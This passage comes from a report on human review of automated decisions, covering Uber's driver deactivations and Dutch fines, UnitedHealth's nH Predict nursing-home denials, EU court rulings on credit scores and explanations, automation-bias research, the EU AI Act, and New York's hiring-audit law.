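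This seems a reasonable compromise, but it gives the driver only part of what he needs. He can check whether Uber counted his cancellations correctly and explain that passengers failed to turn up, but he can't argue that the threshold is wrong, for example because it catches honest drivers who work near a busy station. An independent auditor who sees the ratio in confidence could make that judgement for every driver at once.

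These rulings gave the drivers a right to an explanation, and money for each day that Uber withheld it, but none of them settled whether the drivers had committed fraud. In a separate case in February 2021, an Amsterdam court had gone further and ordered Uber to reinstate drivers and pay €100,474 in damages. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, however, the court decided that case by default because Uber had not attended the hearing. Uber said it had not known about the case and applied to have the judgment set aside.

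### The French complaint and the fine of 2026

While the four drivers were in court, a much larger group turned to data protection regulators. In June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP), which opened an investigation in April 2021.

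The complaint led to three fines. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. In the third decision, dated 17 August 2026, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations from 2018 to 2022, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR so far. It found that Uber had made automated decisions unlawfully and had not told drivers enough about them.

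The four drivers in the court case had permanently lost their accounts for alleged fraud, and the parties disputed how much Uber's reviewers had contributed to those decisions. The AP, by contrast, dealt mainly with deactivations in which it found that no person had taken part in the decision.

| Type of deactivation | Finding | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, for alleged fraud | In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown meaningful review for three of four drivers. | Two trained employees had to agree in each case. |
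| Temporary, for suspected fraud | In 2026 the AP found that software suspended drivers with no human involvement. | The suspensions were usually brief. |
| Temporary or permanent, for low customer ratings | In 2026 the AP found that software suspended drivers and sometimes removed them for good. | Uber never automated a permanent deactivation. |

Uber has appealed. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about how to interpret the facts of the temporary suspensions. Software suspended drivers it had flagged for taking needless detours to raise the fare, or for accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Uber reasonably argues that a company needs to stop a fraud while it investigates, and that a short suspension does less harm than a dismissal. But drivers are paid by the ride, so they earn nothing through Uber while suspended, and Uber has not said publicly how long its "brief" suspensions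 lasted. The suspected frauds also cost money but did not endanger passengers, so in many cases Uber could presumably have withheld the disputed fare and let the driver keep working until someone had reviewed the evidence.

The two sides disagree about whether Uber automated permanent deactivations for low ratings. CNA, which carried a Reuters report on the decision, says Uber flatly denied ever doing so. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. But that is a journalist's paraphrase, and it is not enough to show that Uber changed its story. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, neither side had released the full decision when the fine became public,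 so outsiders could not check the evidence, which the appeal should bring out.

### What the figure of 126 drivers implies

Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because so few people were affected. It says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In its statement on its first fine from the French complaint (reproduced in *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*), the AP put the number of Uber drivers in Europe at about 120,000. If both figures are right, about one driver in 950 lost an account this way that year.

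The figure of 126 cases supports a smaller fine, but it also weakens any claim that Uber could not have complied. If two employees had each spent an hour on every case, the work would have taken 252 hours, or between six and seven weeks for one full-time employee. Uber could easily have afforded prior review at this volume.

The count also leaves out everyone the software suspended temporarily. There may have been far more of these suspensions, and reviewing each one beforehand would have taken more staff time and let more fraud continue during the review. The AP has not published a total for them, so nobody outside Uber and the AP can say how much more.

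### How the fine relates to the 4% ceiling

The fine was 1.85% of Uber's worldwide annual turnover, less than half the 4% maximum that the GDPR sets for a fine of this kind. The AP put Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, according to the trade publication PPC Land, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* incorrectly reports that the AP imposed the maximum. Engadget probably mistook the upper limit for the amount.

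The AP based the fine on turnover in 2025, three years after the conduct ended. A late decision can therefore lead to a larger fine than an early one if the company grows in the meantime.

The fine covers more than the deactivations of these 126 drivers. It also covers temporary suspensions, deactivations in other years and the failure to inform drivers, so dividing it by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading. The AP's published summary does not break down the fine, so readers cannot tell how much of it was for the missing human reviews.

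### Whether a fine deters after six years

The AP decided six years and two months after the first complaint, and about four years after the conduct ended. The appeal will add to the delay, and such appeals often take years. It is unclear whether a fine imposed so late is likely to change what companies do.

Delay alone matters less than one might expect. If a company in 2020 foresees an €825 million fine six years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine is equivalent to paying about €466 million in 2020, a little more than half the full amount.

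The chance of being fined at all makes a much bigger difference. If the company thinks there is one chance in twenty, the expected cost falls to about €23 million. The real odds are hard to estimate. PPC Land cites statistics from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. Many of those cases must have been trivial, so a large company facing 170 organised complainants ran a higher risk than that. But fines are often reduced or cancelled later. An analysis from May 2026 found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to then. Uber is contesting all three fines that came from the French complaint.

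Even €23 million is far more than the cost of 252 hours of staff time a year. A company that compared the two in 2020 would have hired the reviewers. So a fine this large can deter even when it is delayed and unlikely, at least where compliance is cheap. The effect is less certain for temporary suspensions, since a company may expect to lose a lot of money to fraud if it has to check every case first. Deterrence also depends on someone at the company making this comparison, and the managers who set a deactivation rule in 2018 may well have left their posts by the time the company pays for it.

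Uber's own conduct provides little evidence either way. The AP accepts that Uber has stopped the practices, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber says it did so years ago. If so, the 2026 fine can't have caused the change. The 2021 investigation, the court cases or the prospect of a fine may have, but Uber has not publicly given its reasons. The effect on other companies that manage workers by score will take longer to see.

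Unlike the fine, the court's penalties in 2023 were prompt but small. At €4,000 a day, they would have cost Uber €1.46 million over a full year, about 0.003% of its turnover in 2025. After 146 days of penalties, Uber had still not given the two drivers what the court had ordered.

A larger fine can't repair the harm that the delay does to drivers. A driver whom the software removed in 2018 had to wait eight years for a regulator to call the removal unlawful. The fine goes to the state, whereas the daily penalties were payable to the two drivers who had not received an explanation. Drivers who want compensation for lost earnings have to sue. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action.

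A separate foundation has already begun a collective action in the Netherlands, on behalf of drivers in seven countries, over pay and the allocation of rides. Uber automates both, and they affect far more drivers than deactivation does. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, an extract from the summons, Uber's automated decisions about pay and ride allocation are also unlawful under Article 22. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The estimate is provisional and comes from one side of a lawsuit. It also rests on data that the foundation obtained through drivers' access requests, and drivers who ask for their data may differ from those who don't. If the court accepts the claim, Article 22 would apply to decisions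 that Uber makes on every ride, which people could not feasibly review beforehand. Uber would then need to qualify for one of the exceptions or set pay differently.

### Moves towards review on request in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but has since loosened them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may automate significant decisions based on its "legitimate interests", meaning business reasons it has weighed against the interests of the people affected. It no longer has to show that a contract requires the automation, that a law permits it or that the person agreed. It must tell people about its automated decisions and offer them a way to contest the result, including review by a human.

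The law firm Mills & Reeve warns in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that this would not necessarily have made Uber's process lawful in Britain, because the safeguards are conditions of using the new basis and the AP found that Uber had not informed its drivers properly. But a company that announced its rules and offered a quick review could probably use software to suspend drivers first and consider their objections afterwards. Drivers would wait without income while staff settled their cases, much as British parents waited for their Child Benefit in 2025.

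The European Commission proposed a change in the same direction in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would clarify that full automation can be allowed even if a person could make the decision. It would also rewrite Article 22, which currently gives individuals a right not to be subject to automated decisions, as a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed.

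According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. That is plausible for the finding on automated decisions, since Uber could have argued that its contracts with drivers required quick action against fraud. The proposed text would have had less effect on the finding that Uber kept drivers poorly informed. Compromise drafts in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, reportedly left out the change to Article 22 in early 2026, and PPC Land still described the legal text as "in flux" that August. The existing article continues to apply until the Council and the European Parliament agree on an amendment.

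Review on request helps only people who know they can ask for it. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that the law entitles them to have a person step in. If the same is true of people whom a system has treated wrongly, review on request would correct only about half of the errors, even if everyone who knew of the right used it and 80% of them succeeded. In practice, many people who know of the right will not use it. A clear notice with each decision would lead more people to ask for review, which is why the duty to inform matters more under the British rules than under the current EU ones.

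The AP has tried to settle what a human reviewer must be able to do. Its draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to do so when the case calls for it. A second draft, of April 2026, covers explanations and how far trade secrets can limit them, the issue Uber and its drivers disputed in 2023. The AP put both drafts out for consultation. Such guidance sets out what the regulator expects of companies, but a court can take a different view.

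For platform workers, a separate EU law may soon matter more than the wording of Article 22. The Platform Work Directive contains its own limits on automated deactivation, as IO+ notes, and these would remain even if the Commission succeeded in changing the GDPR. The directive also requires member states to presume that certain platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) gives December 2026 as the deadline for this. The presumption may not help every driver. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber drivers were independent contractors, partly because they could work for several platforms and carried their own business risk. Contractors generally can't rely on unfair dismissal law, but Article 22 still protects them because it applies to anyone whose personal data a company uses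 to make decisions about them.

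## Scores that settle the matter before a person signs: UnitedHealth and SCHUFA

Uber could not show that its reviewers had influenced the decision to remove a driver. Private health insurers in the United States have stronger evidence of human review, because a doctor signs each decision to stop paying for a patient's nursing-home care. But before the doctor signs, a computer may have predicted the day the patient should leave, and managers may have told staff to keep to that day. Families in Minnesota are suing the largest of these insurers, UnitedHealth, over whether the doctors actually made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has answered a similar question about credit scores.

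### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, lets its members choose a private plan instead, called a Medicare Advantage plan. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital. A private insurer can stop paying sooner if it concludes that the patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria, and it saves money on each day it doesn't cover.

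Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reconstructed her case in a 2023 series, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage its members' nursing-home care. NaviHealth used a prediction tool, nH Predict, which compares details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of 6 million past patients to find similar cases. It uses those patients' records to estimate how long the new patient will stay and sets a target discharge date.

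The estimate for Walter was 16.6 days. NaviHealth's staff repeatedly cited it when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited it again when saying that she had recovered enough and no longer met Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan stopped paying on the 17th day.

According to that month's medical notes, Walter was in extreme pain and could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings on her care and then had to enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

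UnitedHealth, which had no part in Walter's case, bought NaviHealth in May 2020 for US$2.5 billion. That August, nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealth member, would need 15 days to recover from surgery on a broken leg, although her doctor had told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. A couple of days after the predicted date, notice came that payment had ended. She lost two appeals and stayed in care for nearly three months, at a cost of almost US$40,000, before a judge ordered full payment.

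In both cases payment stopped close to the predicted date, but that doesn't prove the prediction caused the decision, because a doctor who had never seen the estimate might have chosen the same day. STAT found these patients through disputes they had won, so their cases can't show how often the process went wrong. The instructions NaviHealth gave its staff are stronger evidence.

### What a 1% target asked of staff

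NaviHealth's case managers gather a patient's records, run the nH Predict tool and decide whether to press for more days or recommend a denial. A physician reviewer then makes the final decision. Internal documents that STAT obtained show that in 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of nH Predict's estimates. For 2023 it cut this to less than 1%. If the tool estimated 100 days in total for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed them no more than 101.

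An average is a poor guide to one person's recovery. Suppose ten patients need 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 22 and 28 days of care. A tool that was right on average but could not tell these patients apart would estimate 16.6 days for each. If the insurer pays for 17 days in every case, the three who recover most slowly lose 2, 5 and 11 days that they need.

The target did not strictly require this, because NaviHealth measured it across all of a case manager's patients. In the example, all ten could stay exactly as long as they needed and the total would still match the estimate. But a margin of 1% leaves almost no room for chance variation. One case manager told STAT of having 27 patients at a time, which comes to about 580 a year if stays last about 17 days. If their needs varied as much as in the example and the tool were right on average, chance alone would still put the case manager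 over the target in about four months out of ten and about one year in five. (The 2023 target also counted patients who left early to go home or back to hospital, which may have given staff some slack.) A case manager who wants to be sure of meeting the target therefore has a reason to resist long stays, whatever the patient's condition.

Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, and that NaviHealth turned down most of their requests for more time. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. If a nurse thought a patient was not safe to leave, a training document instructed staff to explain that the estimate came from comparison with similar patients and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

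UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told STAT that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". NaviHealth said the target was one of several measures, used company-wide data and did not apply to any individual patient's care. It described the tool as a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan for what a patient will need. Several former employees agreed that it was useful for this, but objected to how managers used it after UnitedHealth took over.

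If the former employees are right, NaviHealth divided the knowledge and authority needed for meaningful review between different staff. Its case managers spoke to patients and had clinical training, but they could not approve a longer stay. The physician reviewers could, but some may not have had the information. In 2021 employees in at least two states complained that a reviewer kept ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at NaviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its reviewers to read every document in a case.

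### Allegations about reversed denials and rare appeals

Two figures from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth have spread widely. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports that the plaintiffs allege the tool has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. No court has tested either number, and UnitedHealth denies the allegations.

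The first figure is also easy to misread. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that the plaintiffs derived it from the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. People presumably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the error rate among denials that nobody appealed may be much lower. Suppose both allegations are true and the 0.2% refers to denials. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 people appeal and 180 win. These figures would be the same whether the other 99,800 denials were all right or all wrong.

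The 0.2% figure may be too low as a general estimate. According to the same newsletter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Those figures cover every kind of treatment and every insurer, so they don't refute an estimate about nursing homes. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials that NaviHealth had processed. If that is correct, NaviHealth had good reason to examine the denials that nobody appealed.

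A successful appeal did not always end the matter either. Gloria Bent won two appeals in July 2022 against decisions to stop paying for her husband's rehabilitation after brain surgery. A third denial came a few days after her second win, and she lost that appeal. The chief operating officer of a New York hospice told STAT that appeals can take up to two and a half years, so patients with three months to live can die before the process ends.

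### What the court in Minnesota has to decide

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth on 14 November 2023, the day STAT published its report on the 1% target. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until his death. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it did not cover his care after the denial and that appeals followed, but it denies any liability.

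The families originally sued for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, according to the Georgetown Litigation Tracker. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that federal Medicare law overrides many state-law claims. Judge John Tunheim accepted this argument for several claims but let the contract claims proceed. Clough (2025) reported the ruling on 13 February 2025 in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*.

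These legal claims survived because UnitedHealth's own documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on their insurance claims. Judge Tunheim could consider, without applying Medicare law, whether the company had kept that promise. This is a narrow basis for a case about automated decisions, since an insurer that had promised nothing about who decides might have avoided the lawsuit's claims altogether. It also makes the dispute more about whether the tool replaced the doctors than about whether the denials were medically right.

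UnitedHealth then tried to narrow the case further by proposing that the parties first exchange evidence only on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. It would then ask for judgment. The court refused in its *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). If the court had agreed, UnitedHealth could have argued from a handful of files, each with a doctor's signature, before anyone had seen how the tool affected thousands of other patients.

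The most important ruling since then is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose the performance reviews and pay of staff who make recommendations about nursing-home care, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company objected that one request rested on a "faulty premise" because, it said, the tool does not make coverage decisions, but the court replied that the parties could argue about that later.

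The court let UnitedHealth withhold the tool's source code, data and rules. That may not matter much in this lawsuit, because to show that doctors followed the estimates, a plaintiff needs to compare the estimates with the doctors' decisions, not know how the software works. The data would matter more to someone trying to show that the estimates were inaccurate.

The order also draws on a US Senate subcommittee investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the families' case, but an insurer that hires a company to reduce nursing-home costs probably changes several things at once. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to 2017, so the families can look for other changes.

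By the autumn of 2026 the two sides were arguing about money. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of the loss is the extra premium that members paid for doctors' reviews they did not get. UnitedHealth sought to raise the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families objected that it was too late, but the court allowed the defence in a *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. If the defence succeeds, the families will have to rely more on other kinds of loss, such as what individual members paid for care, which is harder to prove for a whole group at once.

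No judge has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise or whether the families can sue on behalf of other members. Before September's changes, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial, more than four years after they sued. In July 2026 their lawyers asked the court to let executors take over from another plaintiff, William Hull (Asp, 2026, *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*).

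### When a credit score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered whether a credit score was already a decision before a lender acted on it. A person identified only as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but refused to say which details it had used or how it weighted them. It argued that it made no decision, since lenders were free to use its scores as they liked.

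On 7 December 2023 the Court rejected this argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low.

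The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA knew but would owe OQ nothing under the rules on automated decisions. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty on SCHUFA, which can explain it. The judgment did not ban credit scoring, because Article 22 has exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid one.

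The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A better test than the overall rate of agreement is whether the lender followed the score when its own staff had evidence against it. A high rate of agreement is not conclusive by itself, because even a careful lender will usually agree with an accurate score.

### The SCHUFA test in a nursing home

The SCHUFA judgment has no force in the United States, but its test is useful for examining the nursing-home cases. Walter's case has the same structure as OQ's. NaviHealth used her personal data to predict something about her, and another company, her insurer, ended payment. The effect on her was at least as serious as the refusal of a loan. The remaining question is whether the insurer drew strongly on the estimate.

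The evidence is fairly strong that the estimate decided Walter's case. The medical director cited it in a statement that she had recovered, and payment stopped on the day it ran out. The 1% target and the former employees' accounts suggest the same for UnitedHealth's members generally. Case managers who asked for more days were presenting evidence against the estimate, and they say they were usually refused. But NaviHealth did not always keep to its first date. It told Gloria Bent that her husband would have to leave by 4 July 2022, then did not issue a denial until 23 July. The documents that UnitedHealth has to produce could settle the question if they show how often reviewers granted requests for more days.

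UnitedHealth says that a medical director makes every adverse decision. If the evidence supports this, it could be a complete defence to the contract claims in Minnesota. It would not be enough under the European test in SCHUFA, because a human at the bank also refused OQ's loan. UnitedHealth would have to show that its doctors gave the estimate limited weight.

A European insurer would also face Article 22's restriction on automated decisions that use health data. Even where one of the article's ordinary exceptions applies, the insurer would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

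American rules have moved partway towards the European position. In 1987 a federal court held in Fox v. Bowen that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy. Since 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare has required private plans to base decisions on the specific patient's circumstances. The agency told STAT that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end care on that prediction alone, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. The word "alone" leaves the same loophole as "solely" in the GDPR, because a clinician who reassesses the patient and then defers to the estimate appears to satisfy the rule.

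### The explanation a company owes

A person who learns that a score decided her case still needs to know what to dispute. The Court of Justice addressed this problem on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances inadequate. The agency resisted giving details of its method, which it regarded as a trade secret.

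The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The company has to give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form. A complicated formula would not meet that requirement, nor would a description of every step in the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed if particular details had been different.

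The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much to disclose. In the Amsterdam litigation, the judge had let Uber keep its fraud threshold secret from a driver. The Court's procedure still allows that outcome, but only after a regulator or court has examined the information.

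An explanation of this kind could have helped Walter. If NaviHealth had told her that the estimate assumed she could walk with little help, and would otherwise have been 30 days, she could have pointed to the notes that said she could not push a walker. These details are invented, since nobody outside the company knows what would have changed her result. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, says NaviHealth never gives her clients the tool's report, and she often finds it only after she has filed a legal complaint. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, if not the report, with doctors and patients.

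Language models make the duty harder to fulfil. A credit agency can recalculate a score with a different income and report the change. A company that uses a language model to assess an application can also change one detail and run it again, but the answer may vary between runs even when the application stays the same. The Court requires an explanation of what actually produced the result. A language model can generate a fluent account of its reasons, but that account may not describe how it reached the result. The Dutch data protection authority addressed decisions made with such opaque models in non-binding draft guidance in 2026.

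### Whether human checking improves decisions

Article 22 and the American rules are based on the assumption that a person who looks at a case will catch the computer's mistakes. Ben Green tested this assumption against earlier research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions without human involvement, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others require that the involvement be meaningful. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimize the use of faulty systems. He proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and submit that evidence for public review.

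Green ran one of the experiments behind this view. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), he and Yiling Chen asked more than 500 online workers to read descriptions of criminal defendants and predict how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some of the workers also saw a computer's risk score. The score improved their predictions, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. They were also bad at judging when the score was right, and it raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges have more training and see more of the evidence than these workers did, so the result is at best suggestive about courts.

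Later experiments have used professionals. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the system.

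Doctors can make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who received correct advice. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, which evidently did not protect them from the errors. The study was small and used written cases. It had no group that worked without advice, so it does not show whether bad advice is worse than none.

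There is also good evidence that people correct computers. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of the staff's decisions with what the tool alone would have done. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone and was 9 points in practice. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better,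 but it shows that staff were not just approving the tool's output.

The Allegheny workers could check the score against what they had heard from the caller and against the family's records, some of which the tool did not use. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment had only a short description, and the computer's prediction already reflected most of it. A broader review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), supports this reading. Across 106 experiments, people working with a system did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where the people alone were more accurate than the system, and worse where the system was more accurate.

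On this evidence, nursing-home care should be a good place for human review, because the case manager can ask the patient to stand up and can find out about an infection that began after the tool made its estimate. NaviHealth's staff did notice such things, according to STAT, but their managers would not accept longer stays, so training in how to resist automation bias would not have helped them much. None of the laboratory experiments measures what happens to a reviewer's judgement when her job depends on agreeing with the computer.

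### What the EU AI Act adds from December 2027

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what a human overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do. High-risk systems include those that assess people's credit or their eligibility for public benefits. Developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer also has to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

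These duties come close to the conditions for meaningful review, but Article 14 does not guarantee the overseer a minimum amount of time per case or forbid an employer to reward agreement with the system. An insurer could give its staff a clearly labelled button for overriding estimates and still discipline those who used it too often. A regulator could argue that such staff lack the authority and support that Article 26 requires, but it would have to look at personnel targets as well as the software.

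Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision that draws on a listed high-risk system significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22, this one applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated. A company therefore can't avoid it by pointing to a doctor or a bank clerk who signed, and the affected person doesn't have to prove that the signature was a formality to find out how the system contributed. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to have the decision changed, so she would need another law for that.

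For the uses listed in the Act, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the EU originally planned. Even then, they might not cover a European version of nH Predict. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive healthcare, and systems that set prices or assess risk for health insurance. A private insurer that predicts when to stop paying for nursing home care does neither in the ordinary sense, so its patients may have to rely on the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment.

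## New York's hiring audits: what a duty to audit achieved

An auditor who compares the results of many cases can tell whether a system turns down one group of people more often than another, which is hard for a doctor or bank clerk who reviews one case at a time. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission such a comparison every year for certain software that screens job applicants. The city passed the law in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023.

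### Which tools the law covers

Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to software that uses machine learning or a similar statistical technique to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation. The law covers such software only if the employer relies on that result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Software that only decides whom to interview can also be covered.

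An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to ask for a different selection process if one is available. The employer isn't required to offer one, so a candidate who objects to the tool may have to withdraw.

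### What the impact ratio measures and leaves out

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 200 women (20%) and 90 of 300 men (30%), the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool would have had to select eight more women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

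A tool can have a good ratio and still be inaccurate. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group but would be useless to the employer. A poor ratio can also have a cause other than bias, since the men who applied may have been better qualified for that job. To find out whether a tool is accurate or biased, an auditor would have to compare its choices with some measure of how well people do the work, and the law doesn't require this.

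The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. It leaves out disability and age. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) attributes this omission partly to industry lobbying, citing earlier research. Auditors may also skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for such small groups are unreliable. In the city's own sample table, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90.

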